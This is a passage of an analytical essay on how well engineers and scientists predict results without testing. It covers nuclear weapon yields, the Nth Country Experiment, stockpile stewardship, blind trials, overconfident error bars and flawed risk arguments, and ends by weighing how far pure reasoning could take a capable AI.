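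The official forecast for Trinity was too low by a factor of six. But by 23 July Oppenheimer had seen the result, and wrote that it had shaped the forecast for both types of bomb. Los Alamos had also spent two years measuring the nuclear properties of the actual material, and air crews had practised with dummy bombs, so only the full-scale test was missing.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built both bombs, cost about $2 billion. Roughly four-fifths went to the plants that produced nuclear material and about 4 percent to Los Alamos.

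### South Africa's six weapons

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and had since dismantled them. International inspectors examined the sites and records and found them consistent with this account. South African engineers had prepared a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but a Soviet satellite photographed it in 1977, and the government abandoned the site under pressure from other countries.

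It is not certain that South Africa's arsenal was untested. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, like that of a nuclear explosion. Many analysts think it was a nuclear test and most often attribute it to Israel, but nobody has established that South Africa took part.

South Africa's programme employed far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, but it still needed a national nuclear industry. The country mined uranium, had run an American-supplied research reactor since 1965, and spent much of the 1970s building an enrichment plant and getting it to work.

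The bombing of Hiroshima tested a forecast of how the bomb would perform, but South Africa never detonated its nuclear weapons. Inspectors could confirm what the country had built, but not whether it would have exploded as intended. The government reportedly planned to reveal the weapons in a crisis to draw in Western help. It may not have needed to know whether they worked, because other countries only had to believe that they might. An untested weapon can therefore be politically useful and dangerous well before an engineer would call it reliable.

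### North Korea's first test

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons, and seven of them got an explosion of several kilotons or more on the first attempt. By comparison, only about half of new rockets succeed on their first launch. However, several of the nuclear countries had help. The Soviet Union's first bomb copied an American design obtained by spies, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. All the countries could also test parts in laboratories.

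North Korea was the exception. Shortly before its first test, on 9 October 2006, its officials told China to expect about 4 kilotons. A week later, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that radioactive debris in air samples had confirmed a nuclear explosion and that the yield was below 1 kiloton. Most outside estimates are between 0.5 and 1 kiloton, so the ratio of measured to predicted yield was between 0.13 and 0.25. The shortfall was nearly as large as that of Koon, the Castle test that produced a tenth of its original forecast.

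The cause is not public, so we cannot tell whether more thought would have caught the error. The 4 kilotons might also have been a figure chosen for diplomatic reasons rather than an engineer's point estimate.

Even so, half a kiloton is about 45 times the yield of the largest conventional bomb in American service, so a device that yields less than predicted can still destroy the centre of a town. North Korea kept testing, and its sixth test, in 2017, yielded well over 100 kilotons.

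### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore began an exercise to find out whether a country without access to classified information could design a nuclear weapon. National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified records with commentary, describes how the laboratory ran it.

The laboratory picked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics, and asked them for a weapon design with a "militarily significant" yield. They could use the laboratory's computers but no classified information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because a facial expression might have given them a hint. The organisers expected the work to take a year. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report that December, after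 about three person-years of work, and the exercise ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

The exercise concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible design. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told the participants that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The participants considered their design credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one.

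The Nth Country Experiment is the closest thing in the history of weapons to a test of what reasoning alone can achieve, and its result should worry anyone who hoped that secrecy alone would prevent proliferation. But Dobson and Selden had outside help. They told the journalist Oliver Burkeman in 2003 that when they wanted an experiment done, they described it on paper and later received a result, without learning whether anyone had run the experiment or only calculated the answer. Either way, the results came from a laboratory with long experience of real tests.

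The verdict on Dobson and Selden's design also came from the test record. After their final briefing, people with access to that record told them whether the design would work. A country with no such record would have had the design but no such verdict. Because nobody built the device, the evaluators' judgement is itself a prediction, although a well-informed one.

Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the scientists of 1942, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of science published since the war.

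The exercise left out obtaining nuclear material and building anything. According to an appendix to the report, the plants would cost about $60 million to build, roughly $600 million in today's money, and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Running them for a year would take around a hundred times as much labour as the whole design had. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, objects to headlines saying the physicists built a bomb, when they had built nothing. The National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to proliferation.

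### The argument from tacit knowledge

A design on paper may also leave out knowledge that nobody has written down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this in a 1995 article on whether people could ever "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy in documents or computer files, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words or symbols and perhaps nobody can.

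"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with weapons designers, who described their computer programs as approximations. Designers learned to judge which results to trust by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their predictions compared with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if testing and design stopped for long enough, the people with this judgement would retire without passing it on. Anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again would then have to reinvent much of the craft, even with the old documents.

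In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi also recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the first atomic bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. Britain and the Soviet Union had a great deal of information about the American bombs but still needed years of work to build their own.

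A later episode supports them. In the 2000s the United States had to resume making a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for an existing warhead. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who had run it were gone. After long delays, engineers found that the original process had depended on a detail whose importance its operators had not realised, so neither a person nor an AI could have learned it from the documents.

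The Nth Country Experiment can be used to argue that a first design requires less unwritten skill than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest, because newcomers produced a credible design in three person-years. But Frank, who ran the briefings on the experiment, held a view close to theirs. He told audiences that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that transferring understanding was much harder.

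Another reply is that countries do acquire the skill. Physics Today asks where newer nuclear states found their workforce if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons scientists. Since those states did find one, the need for tacit knowledge can slow a determined state without stopping it. MacKenzie and Spinardi could accept this, since they claimed only that the craft would need to be reinvented. How long reinvention takes is still disputed, but computers have probably shortened it by letting designers calculate some of what they once judged by experience.

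One can also accept that tacit knowledge exists and still doubt that it is the main obstacle. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a country needs besides the will to build a weapon, including nuclear material, processing plants, money, and institutions able to manage a large construction project, most of which knowledge cannot replace. Even Ritchie (2023), who wants to make disarmament hard to reverse, treats the loss of tacit knowledge in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions.

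The argument therefore seems strongest for manufacture and for judging how far to trust a prediction. It is weakest for a rough first design, which matters most to someone who does not need high reliability.

### How the United States certifies weapons it does not test

MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing just as the United States began such an experiment on itself. Congress temporarily halted nuclear testing in 1992, and successive presidents have kept to the halt. By then, the United States had conducted 1,054 tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The Russian state news agency TASS gives 1,030 out of 2,056 worldwide; the American figure also includes 24 tests held jointly with Britain. On either count, the United States has conducted about half of all nuclear tests.

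In 1993 the government began a programme called stockpile stewardship to keep the weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Technicians examine weapons from the stockpile for signs of ageing and test their parts. Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the agency runs more than 1,000 such tests a year. Physicists also conduct subcritical experiments, which are held underground and never start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. By May 2024 they had done 34 since the moratorium began, and the NNSA aims to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Physicists use supercomputer simulations to relate these measurements to how a complete weapon would behave, and they check the simulations against data from the old nuclear tests. Every year the directors of the three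 weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report their assessments of the stockpile to the president and Congress.

The laboratories express their confidence partly as a ratio:

confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

If a switch needs 100 units of force to close and its spring delivers 130, the margin is 30. If the predicted force could be off by 15, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, which is comfortable. If the spring weakens with age until it delivers 115, the ratio falls to 1, and an engineer should replace the spring.

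An engineer can calculate the margin from a model but, as Easterling argued, has to estimate the uncertainty by comparing the model with experiments. American physicists can compare their simulations with the results of decades of nuclear tests. A designer with the same programs but no test results could calculate the same margin, but would have little basis for saying whether the error was 15 or 50.

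The laboratories also have an easier task than a new designer would. The weapons in the stockpile descend from designs that exploded successfully before 1992, so the physicists mostly need to know whether ageing or replacement parts have changed them too much. For a substantially new design, they would have to extrapolate from past tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear new warheads could lead to demands for explosive tests.

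The agency has kept measuring as its computing has grown. Williams told the senators that the agency has used AI in the weapons programme since 2017 and would spend about $600 million on it in 2026, and he described AI as a complement to its computers and physics models. For the 2026 budget year, the NNSA asked for $4.2 billion for the programme that covers much of this research and engineering, $1.1 billion more than the year before. Because experiments are expensive, the laboratories would have good reason to replace them with thought if they could.

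Certification may get harder as people retire. A designer who was 30 at the last test in 1992 is 64 in 2026. At the same hearing, Senator Mark Kelly said that many of the weapons programme's specialists were retiring and hard to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted this loss of skill. The United States has slowed it by keeping its designers working on simulations and experiments.

### The dispute over resuming tests

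On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, and that it already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, while others thought it meant missile tests. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but the administration did not rule out explosive tests later.

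Trump's appointees had seen no technical need for such tests. At his confirmation hearing in April 2025, Williams said he would not advise resuming them and would rely on data from past tests, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (Salem, 2025) reports that David Beck, the nominee to run the NNSA's weapons programmes, gave senators a similar answer three weeks before the order. Officials spoke more carefully after the order. In January, Williams said it was "certainly not my job to agree" with Trump about testing (Salem, 2026, *NNSA's Williams*).

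Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US nuclear forces, endorsed the finding that the arsenal is reliable and needs no explosive tests (Landay, *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*). The same week, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told another Senate panel that the administration was still deciding how to carry out the order, and he did not rule out full-scale underground tests.

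At the May 2026 hearing, Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where most American tests took place, pressed Wright for a yes or no. He answered that "there is not a need for explosive testing" to assure reliability, but that the president might have other reasons to test. Williams agreed and called the decision partly geopolitical.

Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new nuclear weapons in the real world and not rely only on computer models. Landay reports that some experts think only explosive tests can verify ageing warheads. Their concern is reasonable in principle, because simulations and component tests could all leave out the same process, just as Bravo's forecasters left one out.

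But a few tests would reveal little about what share of warheads would work. To be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of a type would work, the laboratories would have to test 59 of them without a failure. One test, however, could expose a serious flaw shared by every unit, which is the kind of error an untested design is most likely to contain. The case for testing is therefore stronger for a new warhead than for an old one whose design has already worked.

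Opponents of renewed testing argue that the United States would lose by it. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote in November 2025 that a restart would let Russia and China catch up, since the United States has run more tests than either and has better computers. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found the same view among the specialists he interviewed. The argument holds only if explosive tests still teach weapons designers things they cannot learn by simulation, since otherwise Russia and China would have little to gain. So the people most confident that the United States can do without tests also see its old test data as a major advantage. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, said that neither science nor military necessity justified testing and that it would endanger people in Nevada.

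The meaning of "an equal basis" depends on what other countries are doing, which is disputed. The administration alleges that Russia and China secretly carried out tests with a nuclear yield in 2019 and 2020. Both deny it, and some experts question the evidence. If the alleged tests were very small, matching them would give physicists some data but would not show that a complete warhead delivers its full yield.

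Russia has said it will respond in kind to any American test. On 24 September 2026 its foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the testing moratorium, as Taisiya Zakharova (2026) reported for the Russian outlet Vesti. Six days later, the NNSA set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada, with no nuclear yield, to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). By early October the administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026).

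## How often expert predictions miss: blind trials and overconfidence

Historians have written a great deal about Castle Bravo because its forecast failed so badly, but they rarely write about small errors, such as a pump that ran 4 percent slower than its designer expected. Suppose engineers make 1,000 pre-test predictions and 50 miss badly. If historians describe 20 of the misses and 10 of the successes, their readers will think that two in three predictions miss badly, when only one in twenty does. Companies may create the opposite bias by advertising their successes and keeping quiet about their failures.

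A fair count of how often expert predictions miss has to include every forecast. Launch records come close, and about half of new rockets succeeded on their first flight, but the records don't include what the builders had predicted. In a blind trial, the organisers measure something, keep the result secret, and collect predictions from many teams before revealing it. The teams usually cannot experiment on the object themselves, so these trials also test reasoning-only capability more closely than most of the historical projects did.

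### A wind turbine in a NASA tunnel

In 2000 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, tested a research turbine 10 metres across in the world's largest wind tunnel, at NASA's Ames centre in California. Gusts and shifting winds make it hard to check calculations against a turbine outdoors, but the wind in the tunnel was steady. Readings taken a week apart were almost identical, so measurement error could not explain why predictions missed.

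The tests ended in May, and the results stayed secret. That September, NREL (2000) sent modellers instructions for a blind phase, to be followed by a calibrated one. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) describes the blind phase, in which 30 experts from 18 organisations used 19 computer programs to predict the turbine's behaviour in up to 20 cases. They had a much more detailed description of the turbine than a designer would have of a proposed prototype.

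The table gives the range of forecasts when the wind blew straight at the turbine. In smooth flow, the air follows the surface of the blades. At higher wind speeds the blades stall, meaning the air breaks away from them.

| Quantity | Conditions | Forecasts (% of measured) | Measured ÷ lowest forecast | Measured ÷ highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Smooth flow | 25–175 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
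| Power | Stall | 30–275 | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| Force bending the blades | Smooth flow | 85–150 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Force bending the blades | Stall | 60–125 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

In smooth flow, the easiest and most familiar condition, the worst power forecast missed by a factor of 4, compared with 2.5 for Castle Bravo's yield. The highest power forecast was 7 times the lowest in smooth flow and about 9 times in stall. The experts had expected trouble in stall, but the disagreement in smooth flow surprised them.

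These ranges show only the most extreme entries, and they tend to widen as more teams enter. The measured values often fell near the average of all the forecasts, so a typical entry was more accurate than the table suggests. Averaging the forecasts might have worked quite well, but no one could have known in advance that the errors would cancel out.

All the experts had the same description of the turbine, so their predictions differed because of their programs and their own choices. The description included several sets of measurements of the blade's cross-section, taken in other wind tunnels on blades that were not rotating. Each expert decided which set to use and how to adjust it for a rotating blade, and the participants suspected that these decisions caused much of the disagreement in smooth flow. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about tacit knowledge, since using the programs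 well depended on experience. It also means that a designer can have plenty of relevant data and still forecast poorly.

Some forecasts were accurate by accident. An expert might overestimate the force on one part of the blade and underestimate it on another, and so get the total right. Simms and colleagues warn that a designer who trusted such a forecast would design a poor blade.

One program clearly did best at predicting both power and loads. It solved the equations for the air flowing around the blade in three dimensions, and it did well even in deep stall. That is somewhat encouraging for a designer with a great deal of computing power. But each case took days to run, and the program could handle only wind from straight ahead. Its user also said it had given poor results for some other blade shapes. One of the 19 programs had to come first, so a single success is weak evidence that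 this one would do so again.

Commercial turbines worked despite these errors because their designers built in a margin. Designers could also avoid turbines whose loads were hard to predict. According to one European participant, manufacturers there were moving away from turbines that rely on stall to limit their power, because the loads were so hard to calculate, and preferred turbines that adjust the angle of their blades.

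### Tearing metal and calculating drag

A single trial cannot show whether forecasts are improving, but Sandia, the weapons laboratory, has run a series of blind trials on how metal tears. In the first, in 2012, thirteen teams predicted where a crack would start and how it would spread in a simple but unfamiliar shape cut from an ordinary commercial alloy. Their methods ranged from short engineering calculations to elaborate simulations. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports a "striking lack of consistency across research groups", although some methods did better than others.

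In 2014 fourteen teams predicted how a titanium alloy would tear when pulled slowly and when pulled faster, including the crack's path, the peak force, and how far the metal would stretch before it cracked. Three laboratories tested the metal independently, which guarded against a mistake by any one of them. Boyce and colleagues found that the teams had modeled the test machine's grip on the metal inconsistently. At the higher speed, the models also needed to include the heat produced as the metal deformed, because it had less time to escape. A team that had checked its model only against slow tests could have missed this, much as the Shuttle's engineers missed the effect of hot air.

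The third trial used 3D-printed stainless steel with holes and internal cavities. The 21 teams generally did better than earlier entrants at predicting how the whole piece would deform and fail. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* suggests that predictions improved because the models had matured and teams had adopted the best practices from earlier rounds. That is probably part of the reason, but each round used a different metal and shape, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from better methods.

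Aircraft engineers hold similar exercises, but many of them are not blind. Since 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has run workshops where teams calculate the drag of the same airliner model. The wind tunnel results were already public at the first workshop, but for the fourth, in 2009, the teams submitted their calculations before anyone had tested the model. Over the series, the teams' drag figures for normal cruise moved closer together, but their figures continued to differ more for conditions where air separates from the wing.

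A companion series of workshops, started in 2010, covers wings with their flaps extended for take-off and landing. Standard methods, which average out the turbulence, have been unreliable near the point where the wing stalls. At the fourth workshop, in 2022, simulations that computed the larger swirls directly did better there, so more computing helped, as it had for the turbine. But a team that already knows the answer can adjust its model to match it, perhaps without meaning to, so a close match at such a workshop is weaker evidence than the same match in a blind trial.

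### Error bars on the constants of physics

Forecasters should also know how far off they might be. Physicists give an estimated error when they measure a constant such as the speed of light, and later measurements show whether that estimate was right. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the record of these estimates in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986.

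*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes a test of how often a new measurement falls far outside the error range of an old one. The test counts a new result as a surprise if it is more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, where the standard deviation is the old measurement's stated uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right, about 2 percent of results would be surprises. The paper puts the actual figure at between 10 and 40 percent. A more detailed breakdown of the same study gives 7 percent for 306 estimates of particle properties, and between 7 and 57 percent for seven other sets of measurements, with a median of 14 percent.

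One cause was bad input data. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later, physicists found that his result was off by 0.6 percent, three times his stated uncertainty. The Wright brothers had made the same kind of mistake when they took k, the air pressure coefficient in their lift equation, from earlier work.

Another cause was what physicists expected to find. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes experiments by Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas in 1915 on a magnetic property of the electron. Their model predicted a value of 1, and they measured 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is about 2. The physicist Samuel Barnett had measured 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

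The speed of light has a similar history. Jeng notes that measurements clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another, often many error bars away. Between 1935 and 1941, for example, they converged on a value 17 kilometres per second too low. Henrion and Fischhoff found only one case among those they examined in which physicists had not understated their errors. It was a comparison of two electrical standards whose ratio should have been 1. Given the stated errors, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of falling so close to 1. Knowing the right answer had probably influenced the experimenters, as it might influence a team at a workshop with public data.

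In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and counted how often they disagreed by more than their combined uncertainty allowed. The first row of the table shows how often this would happen if errors followed a bell curve and researchers had estimated them correctly.

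| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 standard uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

A disagreement of more than 5 standard uncertainties should occur about once in 1.75 million pairs of measurements, but for the physical constants it occurred about once in 13. Agreement was worst in comparisons between laboratories, where several laboratories measure the same sample, such as a piece of wood of unknown age, without knowing the expected value or one another's results. These comparisons are in effect blind trials. Bailey thinks that expectations make other measurements look more consistent than they are, because researchers recheck a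 surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

Measurements in nuclear and particle physics have become more accurate, with uncertainties halving roughly every 15 years. But in most of the fields Bailey examined, recent measurements disagree by large multiples of their stated uncertainty about as often as older ones did, so the error bars have not become more trustworthy. Some groups do much better, including six leading national laboratories when they measure standards such as mass and length. The same laboratories had far more large disagreements when they analysed chemical samples, so a good record on one kind of problem may not carry over to another.

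The stated uncertainty of published data is often too small. For a designer who relies on the data, this overconfidence is dangerous only when the device is sensitive to the input, as the Wrights' glider was to k. Before the Second World War, the accepted value of the speed of light was wrong by less than 0.01 percent, which would not have spoiled any device of the time.

### Why overconfidence makes tests look unnecessary

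People also give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate by judgement. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people, including experts, give a range they are 98 percent sure contains the true value, the value typically falls outside it 20 to 45 percent of the time.

Forecasters do not necessarily become less overconfident as they get more information. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, the US Department of Energy forecast the country's energy use in 1990 and gave a range for each figure. The 1987 forecasts were generally closer, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were as large relative to the ranges as before.

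Weather forecasters are a well-known exception because their rain forecasts are well calibrated. They make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Someone designing the first device of its kind has neither advantage, and a designer who never measures anything would get no such feedback.

Overconfidence can also make a test seem less valuable than it is. Suppose a company expects a new machine to earn $1 million and believes this estimate could be off by at most $1 million in either direction. The company then believes the machine cannot lose money, so a test would not change its decision to build and seems worth nothing. But suppose the error could be as much as $3 million either way, with every value in between equally likely. The result could then be anything from a $2 million loss to a $4 million profit. The machine would lose money one time in three, and the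 average loss in those cases would be $1 million. A test that revealed the result in advance would therefore be worth about $333,000.

The arithmetic follows an example from Hammitt and Shlyakhter, who also construct a case where overconfidence makes information look more valuable than it is. They expect that in problems of risk, overconfidence more often leads people to undervalue information. If they are right, overconfident designers, who most need a test, are often the least likely to ask for one.

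### The chance that the calculation is flawed

Error bars account only for sources of error that somebody has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula also includes the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed. Its second term, P(X | not A) P(not A), is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose an engineer calculates that a new dam has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing in any year. Suppose also that one in 200 such calculations contains a serious flaw, and that dams with flawed calculations fail at a rate of 1 in 500 per year. The annual risk from a flawed calculation is then 1/200 × 1/500, or 1 in 100,000. That is 100 times the engineer's figure and about 99 percent of the total risk. Refining the calculation until it gives 1 in a billion would therefore barely change the total, but having a colleague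 check it would cut the total almost in half if the check halved the chance of a flaw.

The correction is small when the calculated risk is moderate, and matters most when something is claimed to be almost impossible or almost certain. The formula therefore applies to predictions that a weapon or rocket will work, as well as to predictions that a disaster won't happen. Suppose a designer calculates that a new device has a 99.9 percent chance of working. If there is a 10 percent chance that the reasoning is unsound, and devices based on unsound reasoning work half the time, the chance of success is about 95 percent.

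Ord and colleagues acknowledge that accurate inputs are unlikely to be available, but think that even crude ones can change how people should treat a calculation. They use retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. A study of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many papers also contain errors that never lead to a retraction. For errors in simple arithmetic, Ord and colleagues use hospital records, where staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time even though lives depend on it.

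They also divide the question into parts. An argument is sound only if its theory is adequate, the model built from that theory is adequate, and the calculation is correct:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

If an engineer is 99.9 percent sure of the theory, 99 percent sure of the model and 99 percent sure of the calculation, there is still about a 2 percent chance that at least one is flawed. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999, was a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

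P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea what value to give it. Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some feared might destroy the Earth. One study put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven at less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, which is over a million times the stated risk.

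The argument did turn out to have a flaw: it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the opposite. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument gave an even tighter upper limit on the risk, less than 1 in a trillion per year. So a flaw can be serious without making disaster more likely, and we can infer little about P(X | not A) from how often arguments are flawed. When a calculation has an enormous margin, as the one about nitrogen in the atmosphere did, most mistakes will not change the conclusion, so it is reasonable to use a much lower P(X | not A) than for an argument that barely succeeds.

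When a probability is unknown, one can ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider, supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The destruction of the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the risk of it would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a value that low. The collider's defenders would have needed to do so, although the calculation does not show that the collider was dangerous.

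Some of those defenders gave much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis for the collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That may be a fair value for P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Using it as the overall risk would require far more confidence in the argument than the history of physics justifies.

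*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds more generally to the complaint about rough numbers. It compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, and argues that people often have to use imprecise probabilities based on expert judgement. When they must decide, doing nothing is also a choice with its own risks.

Ord and colleagues reject another objection, that the formula would forbid everything because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They see no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and a published risk of 1 in a billion should stand, the 10 percent chance that the risk should be 1 in a million raises the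 overall estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

Their remedies are mostly ways to make a flaw less likely. They suggest having other people repeat the calculation independently, and having one team try to show that the risk is real while another assesses it neutrally. If the same method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with what has happened. The safety analysis that Mangano co-wrote used another remedy, giving several arguments that do not all depend on the same assumption. The first was that any tiny black holes made by the collider would decay almost at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from them. If both arguments were wrong, either the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth during its natural lifetime,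 or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

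## The dispute over how far reasoning alone could take an AI

Independent checking makes a flawed calculation less likely, and an AI could do far more of it than any human team, because thousands of copies could check one another's work. Writers on AI disagree about how much this would achieve, mostly about how many experiments a very capable reasoner would still need and how long those would take. Few claim that it would need none, or that reasoning can never replace an experiment.

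### How thought might replace experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a bold case for the power of reasoning in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They first concede that an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would still have to wait for experiments. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

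But they expect the AI to shorten the time spent on tests too. Sometimes earlier observations already contain the answer. Sometimes a faster test gives the same information, or many quick, unreliable tests together are as good as one slow, reliable test. An AI could also run several tests at once and separate the mixed results by reasoning, or skip the tests and build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

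Human engineers have succeeded with several of these methods. The Wrights had read a book that contained a better value for their air pressure coefficient, and their wind tunnel let them try 200 wing shapes in a winter instead of one glider a year. Hanford's extra fuel tubes worked no matter which fission product was absorbing the neutrons.

The other methods have limits that faster thinking does not remove. If each of 15 tests has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 95 percent of the time, but only if their errors are independent. Before Artemis I, NASA's ground tests of Orion's heat shield heated it too strongly, so more of the same tests would have been just as misleading. Untangling mixed results fails when two explanations fit them equally well. Rival reconstructions of Bravo's fallout fit equally well until oceanographers sampled the seawater after a later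 test.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. By their count, the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

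The eight years seem to run from 1911, and Einstein changed his prediction during them. In 1911 he calculated that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by an angle of

2GM ÷ (c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. That comes to about 0.9 arcseconds, or a four-thousandth of a degree. In the finished theory of 1915 the 2 became a 4, and the eclipse photographs supported the larger figure. Einstein had found the missing factor of two without measuring any starlight, which helps Yudkowsky and Soares. But anyone who had trusted his reasoning in 1911 would have been wrong by that factor.

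Mercury is also a mixed example. Astronomers had spent generations collecting the data, and Urbain Le Verrier, a very good reasoner, had already misread them. In 1846 he explained the odd motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later explained Mercury's drift the same way, but the planet he proposed, known as Vulcan, does not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a better reasoner would have distrusted Vulcan, since Le Verrier could adjust its mass and orbit to fit. But he could adjust Neptune's too, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out that only Neptune was real.

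They also mention GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, so the system would work either way. (In the usual account, there was one clock, with a correction that controllers could switch on, which gave the same protection.) Preparing for both possibilities was easy because the engineers had only one doubt, with two possible answers. Ten such doubts would have 1,024 combinations of answers, and a design that works for all of them may be impossible or too heavy to fly.

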